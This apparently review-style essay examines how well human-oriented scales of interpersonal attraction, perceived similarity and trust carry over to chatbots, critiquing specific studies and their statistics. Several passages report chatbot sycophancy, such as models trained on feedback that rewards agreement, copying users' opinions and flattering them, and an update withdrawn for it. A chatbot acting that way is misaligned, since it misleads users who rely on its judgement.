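People may keep a chatbot company out of pity, but many go back to one because they like it or find that it works well. Communication researchers treat both the liking and the judgment that it works well as forms of interpersonal attraction, a favourable view of another person that usually comes with a wish to spend time or work with them. A common measure of attraction is the 1974 questionnaire about classmates, from which Rehani and colleagues took the friendship statement they reworded for a chatbot.

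### The three parts of the 1974 scale

McCroskey and McCain, in *The Measurement of Interpersonal Attraction*, thought attraction was worth measuring because people talk more to those who attract them and are more open to their influence. Earlier research had suggested that there was more than one kind. One study had separated liking someone from respecting them as a partner in a task, and another had found that looks had the largest effect on how much people liked a date. McCroskey and McCain therefore divided attraction into three parts. Social attraction is wanting someone's company, task attraction is wanting to work with them, and physical attraction is finding their looks appealing.

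Social, task and physical attraction each had ten statements, half favourable and half unfavourable. Factor analysis of 215 undergraduates' ratings of their classmates produced three factors, which together accounted for 49 percent of the variation. An item counted toward a factor only if it loaded at least 0.60 on that factor and no higher than 0.40 on the others. Eighteen of the thirty items met both criteria.

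| Part | Strongest item | Loading (sign omitted) | Items that passed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | "I think he (she) could be a friend of mine" | 0.76 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Physical | "I think he (she) is quite handsome (pretty)" | 0.85 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Task | "I couldn't get anything accomplished with him (her)" | 0.66 | 5 | 0.86 |

McCroskey and McCain wrote the item "He (she) would be fun to work with" to measure task attraction, but it failed because it loaded mainly on the social factor (0.56, against 0.15 for task). An item on pleasantness failed because it loaded on both the social and physical factors. Students who expected a classmate to be pleasant company also tended to find that classmate good-looking. Researchers who later used the scale for comedians and newscasters on a screen found the same three factors, but slightly different items defined each factor for the comedians.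 McCroskey and McCain had expected such differences when the target changed, and a chatbot is a much bigger change from a classmate than a comedian is.

Some later studies of people have questioned the three-factor structure, and reliability has varied considerably between studies. In 2006 McCroskey and two colleagues concluded that the original scale was reasonably reliable and valid, but they published a revised version and recommended it for future research. Fang and colleagues and Rehani and colleagues nevertheless cite the 1974 original. *Measures of Interpersonal Attraction*, which sets out an 18-item version, warns against adding the three parts into one total, because a good friend may be a poor colleague. The parts also perform very differently with chatbots.

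### Friendship with something that has no friends

*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction* (2026), a study of how language models and people rate descriptions of personalities, treats social attraction as friendship potential, ease of interaction, social fit and likability. Likability and ease of interaction carry over to chatbots fairly easily. The study's hypothesis is that warmth, emotional understanding and calm behaviour in conflicts raise ratings, while contempt or volatility lowers them. Companies generally train chatbots to be warm and even-tempered, so a chatbot should be rated well on these traits.

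Items about friendship and social fit are harder to apply to chatbots. One item says that the other person would not fit into the user's circle of friends. A chatbot cannot join a circle of friends as a person would, so some users will agree with the item however much they like the chatbot, while others will take it to be about personality and disagree. "We could never establish a personal friendship with each other" has the same problem, because "each other" implies a friendship on both sides.

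If some users read the statements literally and others figuratively, the scale can rank them in the wrong order. A user who talks to a chatbot every evening with great pleasure, but takes every statement literally, might give a 5 to having a friendly chat and to pleasantness, a 3 to the statement about being a friend, a 1 to the chatbot being difficult to meet, and a 5 to both unfavourable items about friendship. After the unfavourable answers are reversed, the total is 20 out of 30. A second user who likes the chatbot only mildly, but reads the statements figuratively, might give a 4 to each favourable item and a 2 to each unfavourable one, for a total of 24. The attraction scale also has only a neutral midpoint for users who find the question of friendship more complicated than yes or no, as some did in the Elon University poll.

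Researchers can avoid the problem by dropping the awkward items. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of attractions and social attributes on peoples’ usage intention*, surveyed 1,553 ChatGPT users through a Chinese survey platform in August 2023. They kept three social items, on whether ChatGPT could be a friend, whether the respondent wanted a friendly conversation with it, and whether it was delightful. All three make sense for a chatbot, but they leave out how a friend fits into a person's wider social life, which the original scale also covers. All three are also worded favourably, so they don't correct for some respondents' tendency to agree with every item.

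Rehani and colleagues kept six social items and called the chatbot only "B", so some participants may have pictured a person when they read the conversation. If they did, the friendship items would have been easy to answer, but the answers would have shown little about friendship with a chatbot.

### Wanting to work with a tool

Task attraction is the easiest part to reword for a chatbot. Rehani and colleagues used "You could count on B getting the job done", which makes sense for a chatbot, but people could also agree with it about a dishwasher without being attracted to it. Agreement means more when the item is about a colleague, because working with someone involves arguing over plans and putting up with moods. McCroskey and McCain describe task attraction as how easy or worthwhile working with the person would be. Working with a chatbot involves fewer such difficulties, apart from the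 need to check its work, so the answer comes close to a rating of usefulness. Fang and colleagues describe their task subscale as measuring how competent users thought the AI was.

The measures of task attraction and competence overlap in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. One of the four task items was about being able to rely on ChatGPT to accomplish a task, while an item in the separate competence scale was "I think ChatGPT is reliable". Another task item, on ChatGPT taking its job very seriously, makes literal sense only for something that can care about its job. Respondents probably took it to mean thoroughness.

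Rehani and colleagues had participants read conversations about moral questions or personal problems, in which the chatbot either flattered the user or challenged the user's view. It isn't obvious what the chatbot's job was in these conversations. Someone who thinks it was to comfort the user could rate the flattering chatbot highly, while someone who thinks it was to give honest advice could give it a low rating.

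An item that offers a choice, such as "I would rather do this with the chatbot than on my own", would come closer to measuring attraction. A user may find a chatbot very useful and still disagree, perhaps because they enjoy the work. Rehani and colleagues also had participants rate how useful and valuable it would be to talk with the chatbot. Comparing those ratings with task attraction would help show whether the task items measure anything more than usefulness.

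### Looks without a body

Most of the physical attraction items don't apply to a chatbot that only writes text. Of the ten that McCroskey and McCain wrote, eight are about looks, clothes or grooming. The other two are "I find him (her) very attractive physically" and "He (she) is repulsive to me", and only the second could easily apply to text.

Zhang and colleagues left out physical attraction because ChatGPT was text-based and had no visible form. This was reasonable for their survey in 2023, but people can now talk to ChatGPT aloud, and many companion chatbots come with a picture.

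Fang and colleagues removed two physical attraction items that referred to visual appearance and kept the rest, although a third of their participants used only text. If they started from the 18-item version, in which all six physical items concern looks or the body, the meaning of the four they kept is doubtful. They describe the subscale as measuring how attractive or appealing users found the AI. But a user could find a chatbot appealing for its voice, its manner or its clever answers, and manner and clever answers already fall under social and task attraction. For a text chatbot, the physical score may therefore be a vaguer measure of social and task attraction.

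Users may also imagine or choose a chatbot's looks. Fang and colleagues suggest that people who type to a chatbot can imagine whatever voice or personality suits them, and they may well imagine a face too. Replika users choose their chatbot's appearance, so a high physical attraction score for Replika partly reflects how happy users are with their own choice, which is different from finding a classmate handsome.

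### Voices and moving faces

A chatbot's voice is a physical feature that people can find attractive. Fang and colleagues assigned people in the voice groups one of two ChatGPT voices, one resembling a man's and the other a woman's. They also instructed the chatbot to be either "delightful, spirited, and captivating" or formal and efficient. People spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the captivating version and 5.56 with the formal one. The instructions changed the words as well as the sound, so the extra time may have nothing to do with how attractive the voice was.

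In Fang and colleagues' trial, people whose assigned voice resembled the opposite gender ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot than people with a voice of their own gender. Because the voices were assigned, users' preferences for a male or female voice cannot explain the difference. But the analysis was exploratory, and it doesn't show that attraction was the reason. Fang and colleagues do not report a significant link between physical attraction scores and loneliness or dependence. Szczuka's experiment with flirtatious voice messages provides more direct evidence about attraction. Men in that experiment found a voice assistant less sexually attractive than a woman.

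Research on faces has mostly used avatars, animated figures that another person controls. In *Facial expressions contribute more than body movements to conversational outcomes* (Oh Kruzic, Kruzic and colleagues, 2020), pairs of strangers played two guessing games, each seeing the other as an avatar on a television screen. The avatars looked the same in every condition, but they copied the partner's facial movements, body movements, both or neither. Among the 248 people in the analysis, those who could see facial movements liked their partner slightly more, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.02). Body movements made no detectable difference.

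In *Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile*, Bailenson and colleagues (2016) exaggerated people's smiles by 50% on their avatars. Average attraction was 5.80 out of 7 with the exaggerated smiles and 5.48 with accurate ones, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). An avatar that only opened and closed its mouth scored 5.60.

Both experiments measured liking for the partner, not opinion of the partner's looks, so they show that a face can affect social attraction. But they concern real people, who had feelings to express, and the evidence on computer-controlled faces is mixed. Oh and colleagues describe one study in which people judged a virtual character more favourably when it smiled and two in which smiling did not improve ratings. In a fourth, smiling improved ratings when people thought they were dealing with a computer but lowered them when people thought the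 partner was human. That study's researchers suspected that the smile, which an experimenter triggered with a button, was not realistic enough for a person. If so, people judge the same face by different standards depending on whether they think a computer or a person controls it.

### When liking and working merge

Oh Kruzic and colleagues measured attraction with eight statements, four intended for social attraction and four for task attraction. Because the two sets looked similar, they ran a parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those that turn up in random data. They found only one such factor, which accounted for 56 percent of the variation, and the eight statements had an alpha of 0.89, so they combined them into a single score.

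The wording explains part of this. The task statements were about enjoying the tasks, having fun with them and finding them interesting, and none was about the partner's competence. Oh Kruzic and colleagues had adapted them from questionnaires other than the 1974 one. In the 1974 questionnaire, the statement about fun at work had already loaded on the social factor instead of the task factor. The situation may explain more, because the partners did almost nothing together except play the games, so they had little besides their enjoyment of the games on which to base liking or disliking each other.

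A third possible reason is the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone affects judgements of their specific qualities. People often assume that a charming colleague is also competent. A strong halo effect can make two distinct qualities look like one in a factor analysis.

A factor analysis can find a single factor even when friendliness and competence are separate qualities. Suppose four items measure friendliness, four measure competence, and every answer also depends partly on a general impression. If the loadings are 0.3 on the general impression and 0.7 on the specific quality, two items about the same quality correlate at 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Two items about different qualities correlate at only 0.3² = 0.09, so the analysis easily finds two factors. If the loadings are reversed, items about the same quality still correlate at 0.58, but items about different qualities correlate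 at 0.7² = 0.49. One factor then accounts for about 59 percent of the variation, the second is too weak to keep, and alpha for all eight items is about 0.90. These figures are close to what Oh Kruzic and colleagues found.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that ChatGPT users distinguish social from task attraction, since the two correlated at only 0.41. A strong halo effect, in which one impression colors the other, seemed likely for text-only chatbots because they show competence and friendliness in the same paragraphs, whereas a colleague shows competence in finished work and friendliness over lunch.

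That survey is weak evidence about structure, however. The researchers had eight constructs, but their exploratory analysis produced ten factors, so the items did not group quite as planned. The figures for social attraction are also inconsistent. Three items with an alpha of 0.85 must correlate at about 0.65 on average, so one factor should account for about 65 percent of their variation, yet Zhang and colleagues report 37 percent. To test whether two constructs are distinct, they compare the square root of that share with the correlation between the constructs. They give the square root as 0.82, but it is 0.61. Social attraction still passes the test, since 0.61 is larger than the correlation of 0.41, but the errors make it hard to rely on the details.

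### Attraction, enjoyment, closeness and love

Merged scores are harder to interpret because attraction is closely related to several other concepts. Enjoyment, for example, is a feeling about an activity, and someone can enjoy arguing with a chatbot they dislike. Rehani and colleagues measured social attraction separately from how pleasant and enjoyable it would be to talk with the chatbot. In the study of avatars, half the attraction score was largely about enjoyment.

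Closeness is a sense of being connected to someone, which Kleinert's experiments measured with pictures of overlapping circles. Attraction can come long before closeness, as when a party guest wants to meet a stranger across the room. It can also fade while closeness remains, as between old friends who get on each other's nerves. People also tend to like those who resemble them, but similarity is a cause of attraction, not a form of it.

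Among related concepts, the scale handles romantic love worst. *I Like You... as a Friend* (2006), a study of friendships between men and women, separates friendship attraction from romantic attraction and from physical or sexual attraction. Each kind can be one-sided and can change over time. The social part of the 1974 scale has no items about romance, and only the physical part comes close, with items such as the one on being "very sexy looking". If researchers drop the physical part, a user who is in love with a companion chatbot may get the same scores as one who sees it as a friendly pen pal. Leaving it out therefore matters much more in a survey of Replika users than in a survey of people who use ChatGPT for spreadsheets.

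### The four tests, part by part

| Test | Social attraction | Task attraction | Physical attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The items make sense | Mostly, except those about a place among friends | Yes, though mainly as ratings of usefulness | Hardly for text, partly for a voice, mostly for an animated figure |
| The items group as before | Uncertain | Uncertain, and items about fun go with liking | Untested in these studies |
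| Equal scores mean equal levels | Doubtful, because users read the items differently | Doubtful, because the jobs differ | Not for text, which has no looks to rate |
| Scores relate to other things as they should | Plausible, but needs a test of behaviour | Probably, but usefulness would give the same result | Little evidence |

None of these studies checked the third test by comparing ratings of a chatbot with ratings of a person. For social attraction, the wording raises a chatbot's score on the item about being difficult to meet and lowers it on the item about a circle of friends. These shifts could cancel out on average, so the totals would look comparable even though individual users' scores were badly wrong.

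Task attraction scores are also hard to compare, because people give chatbots and colleagues different work. A 5 for a chatbot that corrects spelling and a 5 for a colleague who negotiates contracts are ratings of success at very different jobs. Having people rate both on the same job would be fairer.

A version of the fourth test follows from the original theory. If attraction makes people talk more and makes them easier to influence, users with higher scores should talk to the chatbot more and follow its advice more often. Fang and colleagues' records of chatting time could be used to check the first prediction. But people also talk to a chatbot because they need help, so time alone cannot separate liking from usefulness. Continued chatting after the work is finished would be better evidence of liking.

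Oh and colleagues gave their participants a similar choice. After the game, each pair had ten minutes to get to know each other and could switch from avatars to meeting in person whenever they both agreed. People who liked their partner more stayed with the avatars longer (a correlation of 0.31), although liking a partner might equally have made someone want to meet sooner. People cannot meet a chatbot in person, so the length of a voluntary conversation with one would be easier to interpret.

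Testing physical attraction to a voice would need a different design, because the words have to stay the same across voices. A researcher could have several voices read identical replies, let users switch between them freely for a month, and then check whether they settled on the voice they rated most attractive.

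## Perceived similarity

Perceived similarity, or homophily, is the belief that another is like oneself or thinks or behaves as one does. The belief can be wrong, as when two people feel very alike after an evening together but disagree about most of what they didn't discuss. People tend to like those who resemble them, which psychologists call the similarity-attraction effect. If the effect extends to machines, users should more readily like a chatbot that seems to think as they do.

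### Byrne's strangers

The psychologist Donn Byrne did much to establish the effect, in experiments that introduced students to people they never met. *Predicting interpersonal attraction toward strangers presented in three different stimulus modes* describes the procedure. The researchers told students that the experiment was about how accurately people judge each other. Each student learned the attitudes of a "stranger" of the same sex and rated the stranger's intelligence, knowledge of current events, morality and adjustment. The ratings that mattered were two others, on how much the student would like the stranger and how much they would like to work with them. Each ran from 1 to 7, and their sum was the attraction score. (It therefore adds together what the 1974 attraction scale keeps apart as social and task attraction.)

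The researchers gave the stranger one of two preset patterns of attitudes, so any similarity existed before the student could like or dislike the stranger. In Byrne's experiments, attraction generally rose with the proportion of shared attitudes. When other researchers repeated one of these experiments face to face, students responded to whether the stranger spoke well of them but not to shared attitudes. Another experiment, with a wider range of agreement, found that both mattered. Chatbots often agree with users and compliment them in the same reply, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

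Montoya and Horton (2013), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*, consider two competing explanations. Byrne's reinforcement explanation is that people enjoy having their views confirmed and come to like whoever confirms them. The other is that people treat attitudes as information about whoever holds them, so a student who favours higher taxes takes a stranger's support for them as a sign of good judgement. The two explanations have different implications for a chatbot that agrees with everybody. Users may still enjoy its agreement, but once they know it would agree with anyone, that agreement gives them no information about its judgement.

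### Actual and perceived similarity

Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, combined 460 results from 313 laboratory and field investigations. Actual similarity, meaning how closely two people's traits or attitudes match, correlated with attraction at 0.47, and perceived similarity at 0.39. The results for actual similarity varied greatly by setting. Actual similarity predicted attraction when people had not interacted, and less strongly when they had interacted briefly, but it had no significant effect in existing relationships. Perceived similarity predicted attraction in all three settings.

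Actual similarity helps predict whom people will like at first, but only perceived similarity predicts how much they like people they already know. Even in speed dating, where people meet about a dozen possible partners for four minutes each, perceived similarity predicted romantic liking and actual similarity did not. Perceived similarity predicted liking much more weakly when people rated their similarity on specific traits than when they rated it in general.

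One reason may be that liking someone makes them seem similar. Moreland and Zajonc, in *Exposure Effects in Person Perception*, showed people photographs of faces, some more often than others, and asked how likeable and how similar to themselves the people in them were. Participants rated the familiar faces higher on both. Familiarity raised perceived similarity mostly by making the faces more likeable, although there was some evidence of a direct link too. The participants had almost nothing except looks on which to judge similarity. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening may likewise come to see it as similar to themselves partly because it is familiar.

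### Four statements about a chatbot

In 1975 McCroskey, Richmond and Daly published a questionnaire on perceived homophily, or similarity, a year after McCroskey and McCain published their attraction scale. In an initial study and four more with varied samples, the answers fell into the same four dimensions: attitude, morality, appearance and background. Respondents saw opinion leaders, the people whose views others follow, as more similar to themselves in attitude, morality and background than other people were. People may follow those who resemble them, or they may see a resemblance in those they already follow.

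*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* used only the attitude dimension, in four statements that participants rated from 1 to 5:

- "The chatbot thinks like me."
- "The chatbot behaves like me."
- "The chatbot is similar to me."
- "The chatbot is like me."

Leaving out appearance and background was sensible, since a text chatbot has neither. The statements also make more sense for a chatbot than the friendship items do, because none of them requires it to do something it cannot. But the last two mean practically the same thing. The four items had an alpha of 0.96, which by the standardised formula implies an average correlation of about 0.86. Participants who disagreed with one item evidently disagreed with the rest, including the one on behaviour, even though a chatbot's behaviour consists only of writing.

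It is also unclear what users compare. Two colleagues who say they are alike may be thinking of their age, home town, children or way of handling a crisis. A chatbot has no age or life history unless a company or user has invented one for a companion character. Otherwise, users can compare only its opinions, its writing style and the personality that style suggests. They may also be comparing the chatbot with other programs rather than with people, as they may when they rate its companionship.

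Shared opinions are the most obvious basis for rating a chatbot as "thinks like me", but also the least reliable, because the chatbot may have copied them from the user. A friend who shares someone's view of a film usually formed it independently, whereas a chatbot can repeat the user's view as soon as it has read it, and would have done the same for a user with the opposite view.

### Matching a personality

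The first similarity experiments with computers matched personalities rather than opinions. In 2000, Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee found that users preferred computer-generated speech with a personality like their own. In a later experiment by Peter Ruijten, people ranked restaurants with the help of an interactive system. Dominant participants rated a dominant system more positively, and submissive participants a submissive one, but the match did not make the system more persuasive. Both results fit the similarity-attraction effect carrying over to machines.

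The 2025 experiment with the four statements tested personality and opinion together on a much larger scale. A representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK each discussed one of five topics, such as taxes on the rich, space exploration or limits on hate speech, with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5. Beforehand, participants completed a personality questionnaire and rated four statements about their topic. The researchers then randomly assigned the chatbot to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against. Each conversation lasted three to five minutes.

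Personality matching did not work as predicted. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted chatbot about equally, but introverts were less satisfied than extroverts with the introverted one. Satisfaction with it rose by about 0.24 points on a five-point scale for each additional point of user extroversion. The researchers suggest that introverts found it harder to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner, that they might prefer a partner who complements them, and that people have grown used to extroverted assistants. These explanations are plausible, but the study was not designed to test them.

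Participants may not have noticed the chatbot's personality, either. When the researchers had GPT-5 classify 50 simulated conversations, it identified the intended personality in 47 and the intended opinion in all 50. This shows that the instructions changed the text, but not that a person chatting for a few minutes saw the chatbot as a fellow introvert.

### Matching an opinion

Agreement had clearer effects. Participants who favoured a motion found the chatbot arguing for it more competent, warm and satisfying than opponents did, and the pattern reversed for the chatbot arguing against it. Trust ratings differed in the same way. The paper labels its figures for these effects as correlations, but they match the slopes in its regression tables. Each additional point in favour of the motion, on a scale from −2 to 2, raised the competence rating of the affirmative chatbot by 0.23 points. The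 regression therefore predicts that someone strongly in favour would rate it about 0.9 points higher, out of 5, than someone strongly against. That gap is sizeable, but most people were nearer the middle, and the whole regression explained only about 4 percent of the variation in competence ratings.

Participants in favour of a motion also took more turns with the chatbot that supported it, by about half a turn for each point. This is a small piece of behavioural evidence that agreement makes people want to talk more, though the five-minute time limit left them little room to do so.

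The researchers chose the chatbot's side at random, so whether it agreed with a participant was also random, and agreement therefore caused the better ratings. The causal role of perceived similarity is less certain. The paper reports that participants saw chatbots that shared their opinions as more similar to themselves, but it gives no number for this and doesn't test whether the perceived similarity caused the liking. People could have enjoyed being agreed with and then, in a good mood, ticked "The chatbot is like me".

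### Similar to everyone

A chatbot can also seem more similar to the user without matching them. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people, mostly students in Los Angeles, talk to a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the instructions to the chatbot varied its warmth and competence, each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, the instructions varied its affective and cognitive empathy in the same way. Every participant met all nine combinations twice, in 18 exchanges, and rated the chatbot after every two exchanges. One question was "How similar to you was the AI?", answered from 1 to 7.

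Raising warmth from minimal to medium increased perceived similarity by 0.84 points, and the same change in competence increased it by 0.71. Each kind of empathy added about 0.3. Going from medium to maximal made no significant difference to perceived similarity, although participants noticed the change in warmth, rating it about a point higher than at the medium level.

None of these instructions mentioned the user's personality or opinions, so the result has at least two possible explanations. Participants may have liked the warmer and more capable versions better and found them more similar to themselves for that reason, as happened with the familiar faces. Or these versions may in some sense have resembled the participants, because most people think of themselves as reasonably kind and capable. The second explanation would account for the levelling off, since few people see themselves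 as maximally warm. The first could also account for it, if a chatbot only needs to stop being cold or useless for people to like it.

Kadambi and colleagues also randomly assigned people to factual topics (biology or American history) or personal ones (relationships or a healthy lifestyle). In the group with varying warmth and competence, similarity averaged 3.07 on personal topics and 2.25 on factual ones. The gap in the empathy group was smaller and not statistically significant. A conversation about the user's partner gives the chatbot more about the user to echo than one about cell division. Still, all of these averages were below the midpoint of 4, so participants on the whole thought the chatbot rather unlike them.

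### Similarity made during the conversation

The attitudes of Byrne's strangers were fixed before the students read them, but chatbots in ordinary use can adapt to their users. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* lists several causes of this, including memory of past conversations and training on human feedback, which rewards a model for agreeing with users. Rehani and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to its chatbot for being too sycophantic, meaning too inclined to flatter and agree.

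Users can hardly tell from a conversation whether a chatbot is copying their opinion. In the sample conversations from the 2025 experiment, the chatbot first asked what the participant thought. When its assigned side happened to match the participant's, its next reply began "Exactly!" A chatbot with no assigned side that was trained to agree could have written the same reply.

Similarity can also grow because the participant's opinion moves toward the chatbot's. A participant who began with no leaning ended the 2025 conversation about 0.2 points closer to the chatbot's side, on the scale from −2 to 2. After such a shift, the participant will correctly report that the two think more alike.

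Adaptation also distorts surveys that compare actual with perceived similarity. Suppose a chatbot comes to agree with every user on nine opinions out of ten. Actual similarity is then 0.9 for everyone, so it cannot correlate with liking, even if agreement were the only reason people liked the chatbot. Perceived similarity would still vary, because some users notice the agreement more than others, and because those who like the chatbot for its jokes may feel more similar to it. The survey would then link liking to perceived but not actual similarity, as Montoya and colleagues found in existing relationships, though for a different reason.

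A chatbot's agreement may matter mainly to the user it agrees with. In two of the studies by Rehani and colleagues, readers' ratings of how uncritically a chatbot agreed with its user had almost no correlation with their social attraction to it (0.02 and 0.05), and ratings of its eagerness to please correlated negatively with attraction (−0.20 and −0.27). But an outsider may be put off by flattery that the user takes as a sign of shared views.

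### Separating the two directions

People can like a chatbot because it seems similar to them, and they can also rate it as similar because they like it. The 2025 experiment found that agreement improved ratings, and Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth increased perceived similarity, so both effects probably occur. But neither experiment held the other influence constant. Instructing a chatbot to be warm may also make it agree more, and Rehani and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them considerably more sycophantic.

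A better experiment would vary shared opinions and warmth independently. Participants would answer twenty opinion questions a week in advance. The chatbot would then state its answers before the participant said anything, randomly assigned to agree on either five or fifteen. A second random draw would make its tone warm or neutral, while a script kept its opinions the same. If similarity causes liking, participants should like the chatbot more when it shares fifteen opinions, whatever its tone. If liking inflates the similarity score, the warm version should score higher on the four statements even though its opinions are identical. Asking participants to predict the chatbot's answers to new, specific questions would give a second measure of perceived similarity, which a general good impression should affect less than it affects "is like me".

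Testing the effect of adaptation would require another group, whose chatbot would wait for the participant's opinions and then agree with fifteen of them. The chatbot that spoke first would have agreed just as often, so any difference in liking would come from who spoke first. The researchers could also tell half of this group that the chatbot agrees with most things people say to it. These participants should like the chatbot less than the others do if people treat agreement as information about its judgement, but the warning should make little difference if people simply enjoy being agreed with.

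## Trust in a chatbot

A user who learns that a chatbot agrees with almost everyone may still like it, but has less reason to trust its opinion of a business plan. Researchers have examined trust scales for machines more thoroughly than scales for empathy, attraction or similarity, so trust offers the best evidence on whether a measure made for people can carry over to chatbots.

### Definitions from three fields

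Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. A traveller who leaves a house key with a neighbour trusts the neighbour in this sense.

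Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three judgements about the other party. Ability is competence in the matter at hand, such as working the burglar alarm. Benevolence is wanting to do the traveller good, and integrity is keeping to principles that the traveller accepts, such as not reading other people's post. A person can have some of these qualities without the others, as when a surgeon has ability and integrity but little benevolence, or a devoted friend is bad with money. Mayer and Davis point out that the 1995 definition separates trust from its outcomes, the risks people then take, such as handing over the key.

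Users are vulnerable to a chatbot when they act on its medical advice. When they tell it a secret, they are vulnerable mostly to the company that stores the conversation.

Johnson and Grayson, studying clients of financial advisers, distinguished cognitive trust, which is confidence in someone's competence and reliability, from affective trust, which is confidence that comes from feeling cared for and secure. Ability clearly belongs with cognitive trust, but researchers disagree about benevolence and integrity. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) cites one study of AI that counted both as affective trust and another that counted both as cognitive. Two papers could therefore report different findings on affective trust simply because they sorted the same questions differently.

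The third field is automation. In 2000 Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a scale for trust in automated systems, which has become the most common trust scale in research on AI. Seven of its twelve statements are favourable, such as one about confidence in the system, and five are unfavourable, such as one about suspicion of it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) reports that most researchers on AI also take their definition of trust from automation. That definition, by Lee and See, describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Lee and See kept the vulnerability but replaced the three judgements about a person with judgements about what a machine does, how it works and why its developers built it, so any good or bad intentions belong to the developers.

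### Trust and distrust

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension because the favourable and unfavourable answers had a correlation of about −0.95. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 American adults. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and in one of them the AI performed badly. The chatbot that performed badly said that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants then filled in Jian and colleagues' scale, with "AI" in place of "system".

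A single-factor model fitted the answers poorly, and a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better. On one common index, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 counts as good, the fit rose from 0.887 to 0.952. On another, where lower is better, even the two-factor model scored 0.103, above the researchers' limit of 0.06.

Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70 when ratings of good and bad AI were pooled. Pooling strengthens the correlation because a chatbot with absurd answers both lowers trust and raises distrust. The averages and spreads that Scharowski and colleagues report imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

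The difference matters when the distrust answers are reversed and all twelve answers are averaged. Suppose a newcomer has no basis for either trust or distrust and answers 1 ("not at all") throughout. The seven trust answers stay at 1, the five distrust answers become 7, and the average is 3.5. A long-time user with moderate trust (3.5) and somewhat stronger distrust (4.5 before reversal) also averages 3.5, so the single score doesn't distinguish someone with no opinion from someone with mixed experience.

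The two factors may also result from how the statements are worded. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive, and people sometimes misread or skip over negative wording, which can make such items group together whatever they are about. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but think separating trust from distrust makes theoretical sense, since a user may trust a chatbot with poems and distrust its scientific references. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, because the scale has no negatively worded trust items.

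Spain and colleagues had already found two factors when they checked the scale for automation, so the split is not peculiar to AI. The second test of transfer is hard to apply to this scale because the original grouping of its items was doubtful.

### Declining to answer

Chatbot users usually have to answer every item on a trust questionnaire, even those that make no sense to them. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) let people rating robots answer "non-applicable to this robot" or "non-applicable to robots in general" in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*.

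In the first study, 78 people read about a robot that guided them to a meeting room, with a pointless detour on the way, and later beckoned them away from an exit sign during a fire. Each person answered one of four questionnaires. Two came from a scale by Ullman and Malle, one about how capable and reliable the robot was and the other about how sincere and ethical it was. On average, participants marked 34.3 percent of the sincere and ethical items as non-applicable to robots in general, against 6.7 percent of the capable and reliable ones. Nobody marked any item this way in the other two questionnaires, which covered the robot's performance and people's willingness to rely on it. Nearly half of the 21 people who saw "principled" said it did not apply to robots in general, and nine said the same of "truthful" and "benevolent". Eight of 21 thought "can be confided in" did not apply to this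 robot, which used no language.

The second study gave some of its 126 participants a different story, in which a humanoid robot promised not to freeze the player's spaceship in a computer game, froze it anyway, and apologised. Participants who could mark items as non-applicable to robots in general did so for 19.4 percent of the sincere and ethical items after the fire story and 4.0 percent after the game story. Both groups were judging robots in general, so people evidently don't have a fixed view of which words apply to machines. The robot's appearance and the situation both differed between the stories, so the study can't show which mattered more. The game story did at least include a promise that the robot broke, so the word "truthful" could apply to its behaviour.

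Average scores hardly changed when people lost the option to decline. For the sincere and ethical items, the average after the fire story was 4.03 out of 7 both with and without the option. After the game, it was 3.20 with the option and 3.43 without it. That difference was not significant, but each group had only about 30 people.

One reason is that items many people declined to answer also drew more answers of "neither disagree nor agree", which count as 4 and so barely change an average already near 4. The other reason is that people who did answer interpreted the words in opposite ways. Some in the first study gave high ratings because they reasoned that a robot can't lie and so must be honest, while others gave low ratings because they reasoned that a robot has no feelings and so can't be sincere. These ratings largely cancel out in an average, but a 6 from the first group and a 2 from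 the second reflect how each respondent understood the word more than how much they trusted the robot.

Chita-Tegmark and colleagues recommend keeping such items, since an item that seems absurd for one robot may suit another. They also recommend including the options to decline and adding one for "not enough information".

### Trust in generative AI

Jian's scale predates chatbots that can talk about anything. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled 72 statements from their own interviews and from existing scales for trust in machines and in people. They used an exploratory analysis of answers from 1,546 people in China and the United States to reduce these to 22 statements in four factors. These factors fitted the answers of another 1,426 people well.

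| Factor | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 6 | "AI is my close friend" |
| Competence trust | 6 | "The AI is reliable" |
| Benevolence and integrity | 5 | "I could talk freely to AI and know that AI would want to listen" |
| Perceived risk | 5 | "The AI is deceptive" |

The competence trust and perceived risk items resemble those in the automation scale. The affective items are closer to the social attraction scale, which includes the statement that someone could be a friend. One affective item is about liking to chat with AI to relax. A person can agree with either statement without being vulnerable to anything, so a high score may reflect fondness more than trust.

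Some of the benevolence items work poorly for chatbots. One is that the AI would not criticise the respondent in front of other people. A friend needs tact and loyalty to hold back such criticism, but no one else is present in a private chat with a chatbot, so a user can agree with the item without crediting the chatbot with any goodwill.

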